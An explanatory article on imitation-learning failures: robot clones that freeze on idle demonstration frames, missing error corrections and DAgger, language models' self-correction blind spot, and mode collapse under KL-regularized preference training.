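Recordings of robot arms often begin with the arm at rest while the operator gets ready. A clone that learns to continue whatever it is doing may never start moving. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how often this happens on a small, inexpensive arm. The task was to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control, and Cowling trained policies on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of them.

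The study compared four kinds of policy over 1,340 trials. Cowling trained ACT, which predicts 100 steps of movement at a time, and Diffusion Policy from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5 had already learned from recordings of other robots, and Cowling trained them further on the new task. Cowling trained one version of π0.5 by retraining the whole part of the network that produces actions, and another by training only a small set of added weights.

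Cowling counted an arm as started if any joint moved at least 60 degrees from its initial position. This threshold separated the arms clearly, because those that failed to start moved at most 47 degrees and the rest moved at least 108. The table covers the 1,070 trials in the main comparison.

| Policy | Never started | Ball in basket |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| π0.5, whole action network retrained | 0 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
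| π0.5, added weights only | 0 of 110 | 4 of 110 |
| SmolVLA | 94 of 200 | 56 of 200 |
| Diffusion Policy, original demonstrations | 106 of 110 | 3 of 110 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 15 of 150 | 49 of 150 |

The motors were working. In the failed trials, the policies commanded positions close to the starting one, so the arms were following their instructions.

The last two rows contain the study's main evidence about the cause. In the median demonstration, the operator did not move for the first 2.8 seconds. Cowling cut these idle openings, 17.4% of all frames, and retrained Diffusion Policy with the same settings. Failures to start fell from 96% to 10%, and nine of the 15 remaining failures occurred with the smallest training set. To check that the improvement didn't come from a change in the arm or the room, Cowling also retrained a policy on the original demonstrations and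 tested it alongside the policies trained on the trimmed data. It failed to start in 9 of 10 trials.

The comparison is imperfect because Cowling tested the two sets of policies on different days and didn't always use the same random seeds for both. Two other policies trained on the original demonstrations froze in only 8 of 20 trials, whereas earlier runs with the same data and seeds had frozen in 27 of 30. Lighting also mattered. The main tests took place in about half the light of the demonstrations. Five Diffusion Policy models trained on the original demonstrations started in 16 of 50 trials in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. This improvement was much smaller than the one from removing the idle start.

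Freezing can distort an overall success rate, as it did for SmolVLA. Its successes rose to 21 of 40 with 50 demonstrations, then fell to 14 and 15 of 40 with 100 and 200, mostly because the arm started less often. Among trials in which it started, it succeeded 66%, 61% and 71% of the time with 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds froze in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 trials. When SmolVLA did start, it took a median of 3.6 seconds to do so, compared with 1.1 for ACT. Cowling did not retrain SmolVLA without the idle lead-in, so the cause of its freezing is less certain.

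### Why some policies froze and others didn't

ACT and π0.5 learned from the same idle openings and started moving every time. Cowling partly attributes the difference to how far ahead each policy predicts. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict 48 and 50 steps, or about 1.6 seconds, which is shorter than the typical idle opening. In the first frames of most demonstrations, the correct prediction for them is therefore to stay still throughout. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, so most of its predictions from the starting position include the arm starting to move. Cowling acknowledges that this explanation fails for π0.5, which also predicts only 50 steps.

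A rough calculation suggests that prediction length can't fully explain Diffusion Policy's idling either. Suppose every demonstration opened with 84 idle frames (2.8 seconds at 30 frames a second) that all looked alike to the policy. Diffusion Policy carries out 24 steps of each prediction before making a new one, and in the last 24 idle frames, the operator would start moving within that many steps. A policy that sampled in proportion to the demonstrations would therefore have a 29% chance of starting to move at each new prediction. It would make about 37 predictions in 30 seconds, and the chance of staying still through all of them is less than 1 in 100,000.

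So a policy that copied these demonstrations faithfully would hesitate briefly and then start. π0.5 did roughly this, with a median start after 1.3 seconds. Diffusion Policy must have given starting to move a much lower probability than the operator's behavior warranted, like the Minecraft clone that can't end a pause. The idle period at the start of the demonstrations made this error possible, but why only some policies made it remains unexplained.

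The amount of training doesn't account for the difference, even though Diffusion Policy was trained on each frame many more times than the other policies and might have memorized the idle openings as a result. ACT never froze with 12 demonstrations, when it was trained on each frame about 130 times, while SmolVLA froze in 19 of 40 trials with 200 demonstrations, when it was trained on each frame about 12 times.

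Cowling notes that OpenVLA, a robot model released in 2024, also froze in tests until its developers removed near-zero actions from the training data. The public code for π0.5 similarly filters idle steps out of one large robot dataset.

### Idling before a difficult movement

Idling can also happen partway through a task. People often slow down just before a delicate step, such as closing a gripper around a glass, and a clone may stop there and never resume. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, using nine simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. The arms idled at some point in 84.9% of the failed trials.

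A stuck policy could be switching rapidly between plans or repeating the same tiny movement. To find out which, Chen and colleagues measured how much the policy's sampled actions varied. The variance in idle states was about one-sixth of the variance elsewhere, so the policy was repeating itself. Sampling helps little in that case because the policy assigns nearly all the probability to staying put.

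Chen and colleagues tried to reduce idling by removing small movements from the demonstrations and having the policy carry out 40 steps of each plan, instead of 20, before taking a new observation. The share of failures that involved idling dropped to 3.5%, but overall performance often got worse, even after extensive tuning. They suggest that the small movements were the ones that required precision, so removing them took away examples of the hardest part of the task.

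They then left the demonstrations unchanged and used idling as a signal to intervene. When the arms had barely moved for a while, the software nudged them back toward their starting position and let the policy continue. This raised the success rate in simulation by an average of 4.4 percentage points without further training. It helped least in tasks that required inserting one object into another, where the objects often ended up in positions unlike those in the demonstrations. The modest gain suggests that idling was often a symptom of some other difficulty, since the policy may still choose the wrong actions once the arm starts moving again.

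Idling also showed where the policy needed more practice. Chen and colleagues collected trials with nudges and trained the policy to repeat the actions from successful trials and avoid those that had led to idling in failed trials. After a first round of 5,000 practice trials, another 250 ordinary trials barely improved the policy, while 250 trials with nudges still helped. They propose using idle states to decide where to ask people for new demonstrations, which would focus demonstrators' time on the moments when care matters most.

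Idling doesn't always come from pauses in the data. In another experiment, a real robot hand learned to insert a connector by imitating an expert policy trained in simulation. The demonstrations contained no pauses to filter out, but the hand still idled in 90% of its failed trials. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulation and the real world, and to details that the robot couldn't perceive. With nudges, success at the full task rose by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the connector, although each figure is based on only 20 trials.

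### When waiting is deliberate

Careful people often wait as a precaution, so a filter that removes null actions to restore other behavior can also remove caution.

Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, tried to remove null actions from their demonstrations while keeping deliberate waiting. The demonstrations came from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. About half of the actions were null actions, and nearly half of those occurred while the character was asleep. The researchers removed everything recorded during sleep, along with other idle runs shorter than 20 steps. They kept longer runs, in which the character might be sheltering from monsters or standing behind a stone that blocks a skeleton's arrows. This filtering reduced the share of null actions to 3%.

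The rule is almost the reverse of the best one in Minecraft, which kept short runs of null actions and removed long ones. In a recording of a person, a long run may mean that the player has stepped away. The demonstrators in *CrafterDojo* were two computer policies trained by trial and error, with rewards for achievements and survival and, for one of them, for gathering items. These policies don't take breaks, so a long wait is more likely to serve a purpose. The length of a pause is only a rough clue to the reason for it, and its meaning depends on the demonstrator.

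The filter improved the clone's score from 95.48 to 97.68 out of 100. Park and colleagues argue that removing all null actions would prevent useful waiting, but they didn't test this, because they compared their filter only with unfiltered data. The clone trained on unfiltered data nearly matched its demonstrators, who averaged 97.3, even though half of its training data was null actions. So a high share of null actions doesn't always lead to collapse. It may do less harm when the reasons for waiting are visible on the screen and the demonstrator responds to them consistently.

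In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model on online videos of more than 1,000 games in which the players displayed their controller inputs on screen. When they used all 71,000 hours, the model predicted the null action too often. They then kept only the segments in which the player gave some input in at least half of the time steps, which left 55% of the data.

A rule like this can remove rare actions along with the waiting. Suppose a player hides for several seconds while a guard walks past, then presses one button. The segment is mostly null actions, so the filter discards all of it, including the button press and the event the player was waiting for.

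Filtering also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep moving. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, ran the released NitroGen model and Pixels2Play, described earlier, in the shooter Quake for five episodes of up to two minutes each. NitroGen stood still for up to 19.3 seconds at a time, and Pixels2Play for up to 34.5 seconds. The test was small, and Malyshau had to devise a way to translate NitroGen's controller inputs into keys and mouse movements. A character can also stand still while the model is pressing keys, for example when walking into a wall.

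The idle lead-in in Cowling's demonstrations had no function in the task. Without it, the policy learns to move as soon as someone switches it on, which was fine for an arm on a table with three felt balls. Removing the lead-in could be dangerous with a larger machine, because the operator may have been waiting for someone to step back, and the recordings don't show what prompted the operator to begin.

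### Rare inputs that a game depends on

Even with null actions removed, a clone may fail to learn the rarest inputs because other actions can still be far more common. In *PLAYER-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that keyboard inputs and mouse movement dominated their original recordings of people playing games. The left mouse button accounted for less than 1% of inputs, although in many games players need it to fire a weapon or strike an opponent.

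They corrected for this when choosing training examples. They sorted the recorded moments into nine overlapping groups by type of input, such as keyboard, mouse movement, clicks, or a key together with a click. A tenth group held everything else, including waiting. They drew each training example from a randomly chosen group, and the tenth group was one-tenth as likely to be chosen as each of the others. Four of the nine groups consisted entirely of moments with a mouse click, so at least 44% of the training examples contained one. Only about 1% came from the group that included waiting.

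Like giving rare actions more weight, this balancing trains the model to click much more often than people did. It also gives the model few examples of when to wait. After this imitation stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning in 16 small games, where it could lose points or time by clicking at the wrong moment.

On 300 Minecraft tasks, imitation raised the success rate of the smaller of the two models only from 9.2% to 10.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 38.3%. But reinforcement learning worked better after imitation. In a separate comparison over 100 steps, the model that had first imitated people improved from 17.7% to 51.7% on Minecraft tasks, while one that had skipped imitation improved from 12.7% to 16.7%. These results don't separate the effect of the balanced examples from the rest of the imitation stage, but they fit the idea that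 trial and error can strengthen an action only if the policy sometimes tries it. Showing the model too many clicks may be worthwhile if later training corrects how often it uses them, but a clone that is put straight into use gets no such correction.

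## Why corrections are missing from what imitators learn

A clone usually makes more mistakes than the people it imitates, so it needs to correct itself more often. But its training data contain few corrections, because skilled people seldom need them. Suppose a demonstrator drifts off course once in 1,000 steps and the clone once in 100. If the clone made corrections only as often as the demonstrator, it would leave nine out of ten of its mistakes uncorrected.

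*RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. Written text has a similar gap, because people edit out their mistakes before anyone reads it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words that often signal a change of mind, such as "wait", "however" and "hmm", in datasets used to fine-tune language models. In five datasets of ordinary answers, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. Length explains part of this difference, since a longer text has more room for any word.

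Developers often keep only successful runs for training, which removes still more corrections. A run that went wrong but eventually succeeded passes this filter. But if someone corrects two mistakes and then fails because of a third, the filter discards both corrections.

### How a small error rate adds up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain what this can cost. Let ε be the chance that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert's own behavior leads to. Let T be the number of steps in a run, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The clone's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

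T²ε

The chance of a mistake in a run of T steps is at most Tε, where ε is the chance of a mistake per step in situations the expert encounters. One mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected extra loss grows at most with the square of T. Ross and colleagues point to tasks where it grows that fast.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 200, the bound is 400, which is too high to be a useful estimate because the run has only 200 steps. For more realistic numbers, suppose the clone has a 0.01 probability at each step of leaving the expert's course, and then acts wrongly until it gets back.

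| Average time to get back | Expected wrong steps out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 |
| 5 steps | 9 |
| 20 steps | 31 |
| 100 steps | 76 |
| Never | 114 |

All five clones would score 99% on held-out recordings of the expert. They differ only in how well they recover, which those recordings hardly test. For the clone that never recovers, doubling the length of a short run from 20 to 40 steps raises the expected number of wrong steps from 2.0 to 7.2, close to the fourfold increase the bound implies.

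The worst case doesn't arise when mistakes have little effect on what the clone sees next. Ross and colleagues also tested such a task, using a program that read handwritten words one letter at a time, with its prediction of the previous letter as an extra input. A wrong prediction changed only that input, not the image of the next letter. Ordinary training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and training on the program's own predictions raised it only to 85.5%. An environment that tends to undo mistakes can also limit the damage, for example if a car's steering tends to return to center.

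### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer first trains a clone in the ordinary way and lets it act. The expert then says what they would have done in each situation the clone reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the clone on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. The data therefore comes to include examples of how to recover from the clone's mistakes.

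The extra cost under DAgger is at most about

uTε

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. With u = 5 and the earlier values of ε and T, the bound is 10 instead of 400. The guarantee assumes that some policy the learner could represent does well in all the collected situations. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for neural networks. If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, which removes the advantage.

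In one experiment, a linear model learned to imitate a person steering a kart around a floating track in a racing game. Training on more of the person's laps didn't make the model fall off less often, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the model no longer fell off at all after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In a second experiment, the expert was a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings didn't show what to do when right up against one. The clone often got stuck there. It also received its last six actions as input, so copying them may have contributed to its getting stuck. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and the clone learned to get free.

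The same idea works for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands or using websites. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to shop in WebShop, a simulated online store, by imitating complete runs from a larger expert model that succeeded 53% of the time. The small models succeeded 24% to 43% of the time before this training and only 15% to 19% after it. The trained models kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns. This resembles action collapse, because a shopping run can contain many searches but ends with a single purchase.

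Zeng and colleagues then let the untrained models act and had the expert mark their mistakes. Training on the expert's corrected actions raised success to between 32% and 59%. When the models also learned to write the expert's explanation of each mistake, success rose to between 59% and 65%. On separate airline and retail customer service tasks, imitating the expert's runs worked about as well as this method for two of the three models. The expert also had information that a human supervisor might lack, such as reference solutions and the scoring criteria. Without it, the gains on the customer service tasks shrank by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

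### Correcting others' mistakes but not one's own

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it rarely starts a correction. Tsui separated these explanations by giving 14 language models the same mistake twice, once in the user's message and once inserted into the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The mistakes ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

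Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after the model's own error / accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, so the models reached the right answer only about a third as often when the mistake was in their own reply as when it was elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The models could evidently make many of these corrections but were too unlikely to start one.

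Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence that the training data matter. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, although the tests were. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

Tsui planted the mistakes behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't measure the share of mistakes that models miss in ordinary use. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. For the rest, the test doesn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to start correcting.

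### Training on corrections can teach a model not to revise

Adding "Wait" works well when an answer is certain to contain a mistake, but a model in use also has to recognize when its answer is already right. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested both abilities by having Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems twice. Before the second attempt, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because the model replaced right answers with wrong ones much more often than it fixed mistakes.

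Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on two kinds of correction records. One kind contained the model's own successful revisions, and the other paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples to each in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. The table compares these approaches with SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method. The last two columns are percentages of all problems.

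| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong-right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong-right pairs, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
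| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In the fifth row, the second attempt never changed whether an answer was right. The model had learned to leave its answer almost unchanged, which is action collapse with "keep the answer" as the dominant action. Even the models trained without right-to-right examples often made no edits. The copying shortcut may be part of the reason, since a first answer predicts much of the second's wording.

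Kumar and colleagues call this failure "behavior collapse" and distinguish it from distribution shift, their other explanation for the poor results. As training on wrong-right pairs went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones. Training on the model's current answers can fix this mismatch but doesn't fix the collapse, which also appeared under ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct second answer. On the training problems, a model can earn that reward just as well by getting the first answer right and then repeating it.

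SCoRe discourages this strategy. Its first stage rewards correct second answers and uses a penalty to keep the model's first answers, including the wrong ones, close to the original model's. Its second stage rewards correctness in both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the second answer's score minus the first's. This bonus increases the reward for correcting a wrong answer and reduces it for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

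The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 percentage points is the difference between losing 11.2 points on the second attempt and gaining 4.4. Most of it comes from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong first answers that it corrected rose only from 9.5% to 14.5%. The gain from first to second attempt was larger in programming, where another Gemini model trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% to 64.6%.

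Reinforcement learning also needs some ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that were weak at mathematical reasoning in Korean. The trained models corrected themselves on only 2% to 29% of the problems they had failed, depending on the model and test.

### Training agents to recover

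Agents already repair many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in computer-use tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, and from 32.8% in Web tasks. Recovery usually took two or three steps. On computer-use tasks where all three models tested made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Both models are now old, so current agents may do better.

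Recovering from only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Differences in task difficulty probably explain part of the gap.

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) studied failures of the tools that agents use, such as a service that times out or returns garbled data. Its results show that an agent trained on successful runs may learn little about recovering from these failures. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on successful runs alone raised its task success rate from 37.5% to 60.4% but lowered its recovery rate from 37.7% to 33.5%. Gemma 3 12B's task success rate rose by 34 percentage points and its recovery rate by only 9 points. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with large gains in both.

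They then inserted failures into recorded runs and had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. Gemma's recovery rate reached 89.7% when it was trained on these examples and could look up the most similar of about 55 stored failures while it worked. The rate was 61.4% without the lookup and 32.8% after training on successful runs alone, so the new examples account for only part of the gain. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results against guidelines that specified the expected recoveries, so the rates may be lower with real tools.

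A tool failure usually produces an error message, but a mistake in reasoning may not produce any signal. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using its own failed solutions to mathematics problems. They cut each failed solution in half and had the model continue it five times. They then trained the model on the continuations that reached the right answer, but not on the faulty first half.

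With 6,000 recovery examples, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 30.0% to 37.5%. The same number of fully successful solutions raised it to 34.7%. Adding more successful solutions eventually lowered accuracy, from 35.3% at 8,000 examples to 30.0% at 10,000. But the recovery examples came only from problems that the model sometimes failed. These problems were probably harder on average, which could explain some of the recovery examples' advantage. The first half of a failed solution may also contain no mistake, in which case the example doesn't teach correction.

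In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt tasks in virtual machines and saved the machine's state whenever the model failed. A stronger model then continued from the saved state, told that the attempt had failed but not why. After filtering, about 10,000 successful recoveries remained. Xie and colleagues used 6,000 for imitation and the tasks behind the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning, in which the agent also practiced recovering from its own latest failures.

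| Training | Tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Imitating recoveries | 25.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with recovery practice | 34.8% |

During training, the agent received a message that its previous attempt had failed, so the examples mainly taught it how to repair a known failure. It received no such message on the benchmark but still improved. However, even the best version recovered from at most 32% of its errors in planning, implementation, checking and time management. It did better only with errors in using commands.

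### Human takeovers and their cost

Robots can't restore a saved state, so researchers usually have a person watch the robot, take control when it is about to fail, and complete the step. Hu and colleagues' operators first move the robot back to a familiar position, then show how to complete the step. The episode ends there, and the robot later learns from both parts by ordinary imitation.

A demonstrator aiming for efficiency would rarely move back to an earlier state, because doing so undoes progress. But moving back is often easier to learn than the step being retried. Getting a shirt's collar onto a hanger takes precision, while the robot can try again from many positions of the shirt on a table. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 94% of the time.

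Hu and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier systems with a tenth of the data and collection time. They tested it on hanging shirts, sealing containers, packing takeout boxes and a simulated assembly task. They note that leading systems trained on more than 5,000 demonstrations of hanging a shirt succeed about 75% of the time.

*π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) trained a robot model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert takeovers. The model also learned to estimate which actions improved the chances of success, so it could learn from poor attempts without simply copying them. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These figures are for the full method, so they don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

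All of these methods use on-policy data, meaning data from situations the learner reached. Such data address covariate shift directly and supply corrections for the mistakes the learner makes. They don't help if the learner can't perceive what led the expert to step in, and SCoRe's results show that on-policy data alone don't prevent collapse.

They also take much more of an expert's time. The kart needed about 15,000 labeled moments before it stopped falling off a single track. Takeovers require fewer labels, but someone has to watch the robot throughout, and the data cover only the failures that this person noticed in time.

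The learner also has to make mistakes to produce the data, which does little harm in a game or a virtual machine but can be dangerous on a road. Pomerleau's shifted camera images avoided this danger for ALVINN, but only because he could calculate the right steering for each image, which is rarely possible in more complicated tasks.

Some mistakes also can't be undone. A robot can put a shirt back on the table, but it can't restore a broken glass, and an agent can't unsend a message. Careful people avoid such mistakes mostly by stopping before they act, and an imitator can learn this from takeovers only if the supervisor steps in before the action.

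## How language models narrow onto typical outputs

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same joke every time. Researchers call this mode collapse, a loss of variety in which a few typical outputs take up most of the probability. A writer known as Janus described it in 2022, soon after developers began training language models to follow instructions. Sil Hamilton looked for it in generated stories in 2023.

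A language model can have mode collapse with or without action collapse, which is when a model responds too little to the situation. For example, a chatbot that tells the same joke whenever it is asked for one about coffee may tell a different joke when asked for one about tea, so its output still depends on the request.

Either problem can arise at several stages, of which only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are imitation. Pretraining is behavioral cloning of text, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in an enormous collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of example answers written by people or other models. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that raters favor. Finally, decoding settings such as temperature determine how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

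### The same words in a million poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 models write roughly 1.1 million poems. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had language models write 70,680 different requests, so that the wording of any one request would have little effect on the results.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". This repetition is closer to action collapse than the repeated coffee joke is, because the poems' subjects varied so much. Models from different companies also converged. When asked for a haiku about incarceration, one began "Cold stone walls confine" and another "Cold steel walls confine".

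In the models' poems, the most common 1% of words made up 46% to 62% of all word occurrences, depending on the model and counting each word once per poem. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50%. In 1,442 published poems by people, the figures were 25% for words and 12% for rhymes. The models' collections were larger, which probably exaggerates this gap, because a larger collection has more distinct words and so more words in its top 1%. The human poems also had a different mix of forms and subjects.

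The models still used rarer words and rhymes. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, and Gemma 3 27B used more than 20,000 different rhyming pairs. Some of these rhymes may be accidental, but Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning they can produce varied poems but seldom do.

This long tail is useful to someone looking for an unusual poem but less reassuring for safety. If a person would give a warning in one case out of 20 and a model gives it in one out of 10,000, the model can still produce the warning but almost never does.

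Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found similar repetition in character names, such as Elara and Elias. They collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. Without countermeasures, two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Forbidding the usual names moved much of the repetition to new names, more of which were invented. Blocking the dominant output evidently doesn't restore variety if the model then concentrates on the next most likely one. The researchers reduced the rate of shared names to 0.4% by having the model propose several sets of names and favoring those that earlier stories had used least.

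Both studies used finished models, so they don't show which stage of training caused the repetition.

### How the reward and the penalty combine

In the usual form of preference training, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give higher scores to the answers they favor. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. The model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. Training maximizes

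average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which uses the reverse KL divergence.

The best possible policy has a simple form, for which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a short proof. With r(y) for the reward of answer y, it is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. One way to see why is to solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the training objective, which becomes

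β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward network, is derived from the same objective (Song, 2026, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*).

For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

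*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain why variety disappears. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. Training therefore never makes an unlikely answer more probable relative to an equally good but more likely one. If the rewards differ even slightly, a weak penalty lets the better answer take over. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

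*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because π\* gives some probability to every answer that had some under the starting model. This is true only in a technical sense, since an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues add that the mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL matters little here, because a language model, unlike a single bell curve, is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks. Whether the model keeps its variety depends mostly on whether its target, π\*, has many peaks, which depends on the rewards, the starting model and β. Switching to a forward KL penalty changes the target, but the new one can be just as narrow.

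They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. The formula can't fully explain this, because with equal rewards π\* keeps the original proportions, so a perfectly trained model would still give both answers.

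*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL penalty counteracts the collapse but can be very weak. If the starting model answers "1" in 60% of cases, the penalty for always answering "1" is β × ln(1/0.6), or about 0.005 when β, the penalty's weight, is 0.01, compared with a reward of 1. If the starting model instead matches the supervisor who stops 4% of the time, the penalty for never stopping is only about 0.0004 at the same β. Chance variation in training could therefore remove the rare action with hardly any effect on the objective.

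GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adjusts the rewards of all sufficiently good answers so that π\* gives them equal probability. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. But equal probabilities can also be wrong for imitation, because a model imitating a supervisor who stops 4% of the time shouldn't stop half the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a large loss of diversity in a model's answers. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on open-ended questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterward, depending on the method. These differences are well within the margin of error.

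### When raters favor typical text

The reward can itself favor common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They use the starting model's log probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's actual quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for π\* gives

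π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The bias raises the original probabilities to a power greater than one. Among answers of equal quality, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. The table shows what happens to two equally good answers.

| Original split | Power 2 (α = β) | Power 3 (α = 2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 69% / 31% | 77% / 23% |
| 96% / 4% | 99.83% / 0.17% | 99.99% / 0.01% |

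An uneven split becomes much more uneven. Raising the probabilities to the power of 3, for example, reduces an action that the starting model took in 4% of cases to about one case in 14,000.

Raters may notice when the rare action is the right one, in which case its r_true is higher than the common action's. But the difference must be α × ln 24, or about 3.2α, just to offset the bias and keep the rare action at 4%.

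To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. The answer that was more typical according to a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A one-standard-deviation increase in the typicality difference raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

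On four preference datasets, five other pretrained models gave the favored answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. One dataset contained GPT-4's preferences rather than people's, so AI raters may have a similar bias.

The HelpSteer result doesn't prove that raters reward familiarity for its own sake, because typical answers may also be clearer or better organized, and so more helpful at the same level of correctness.

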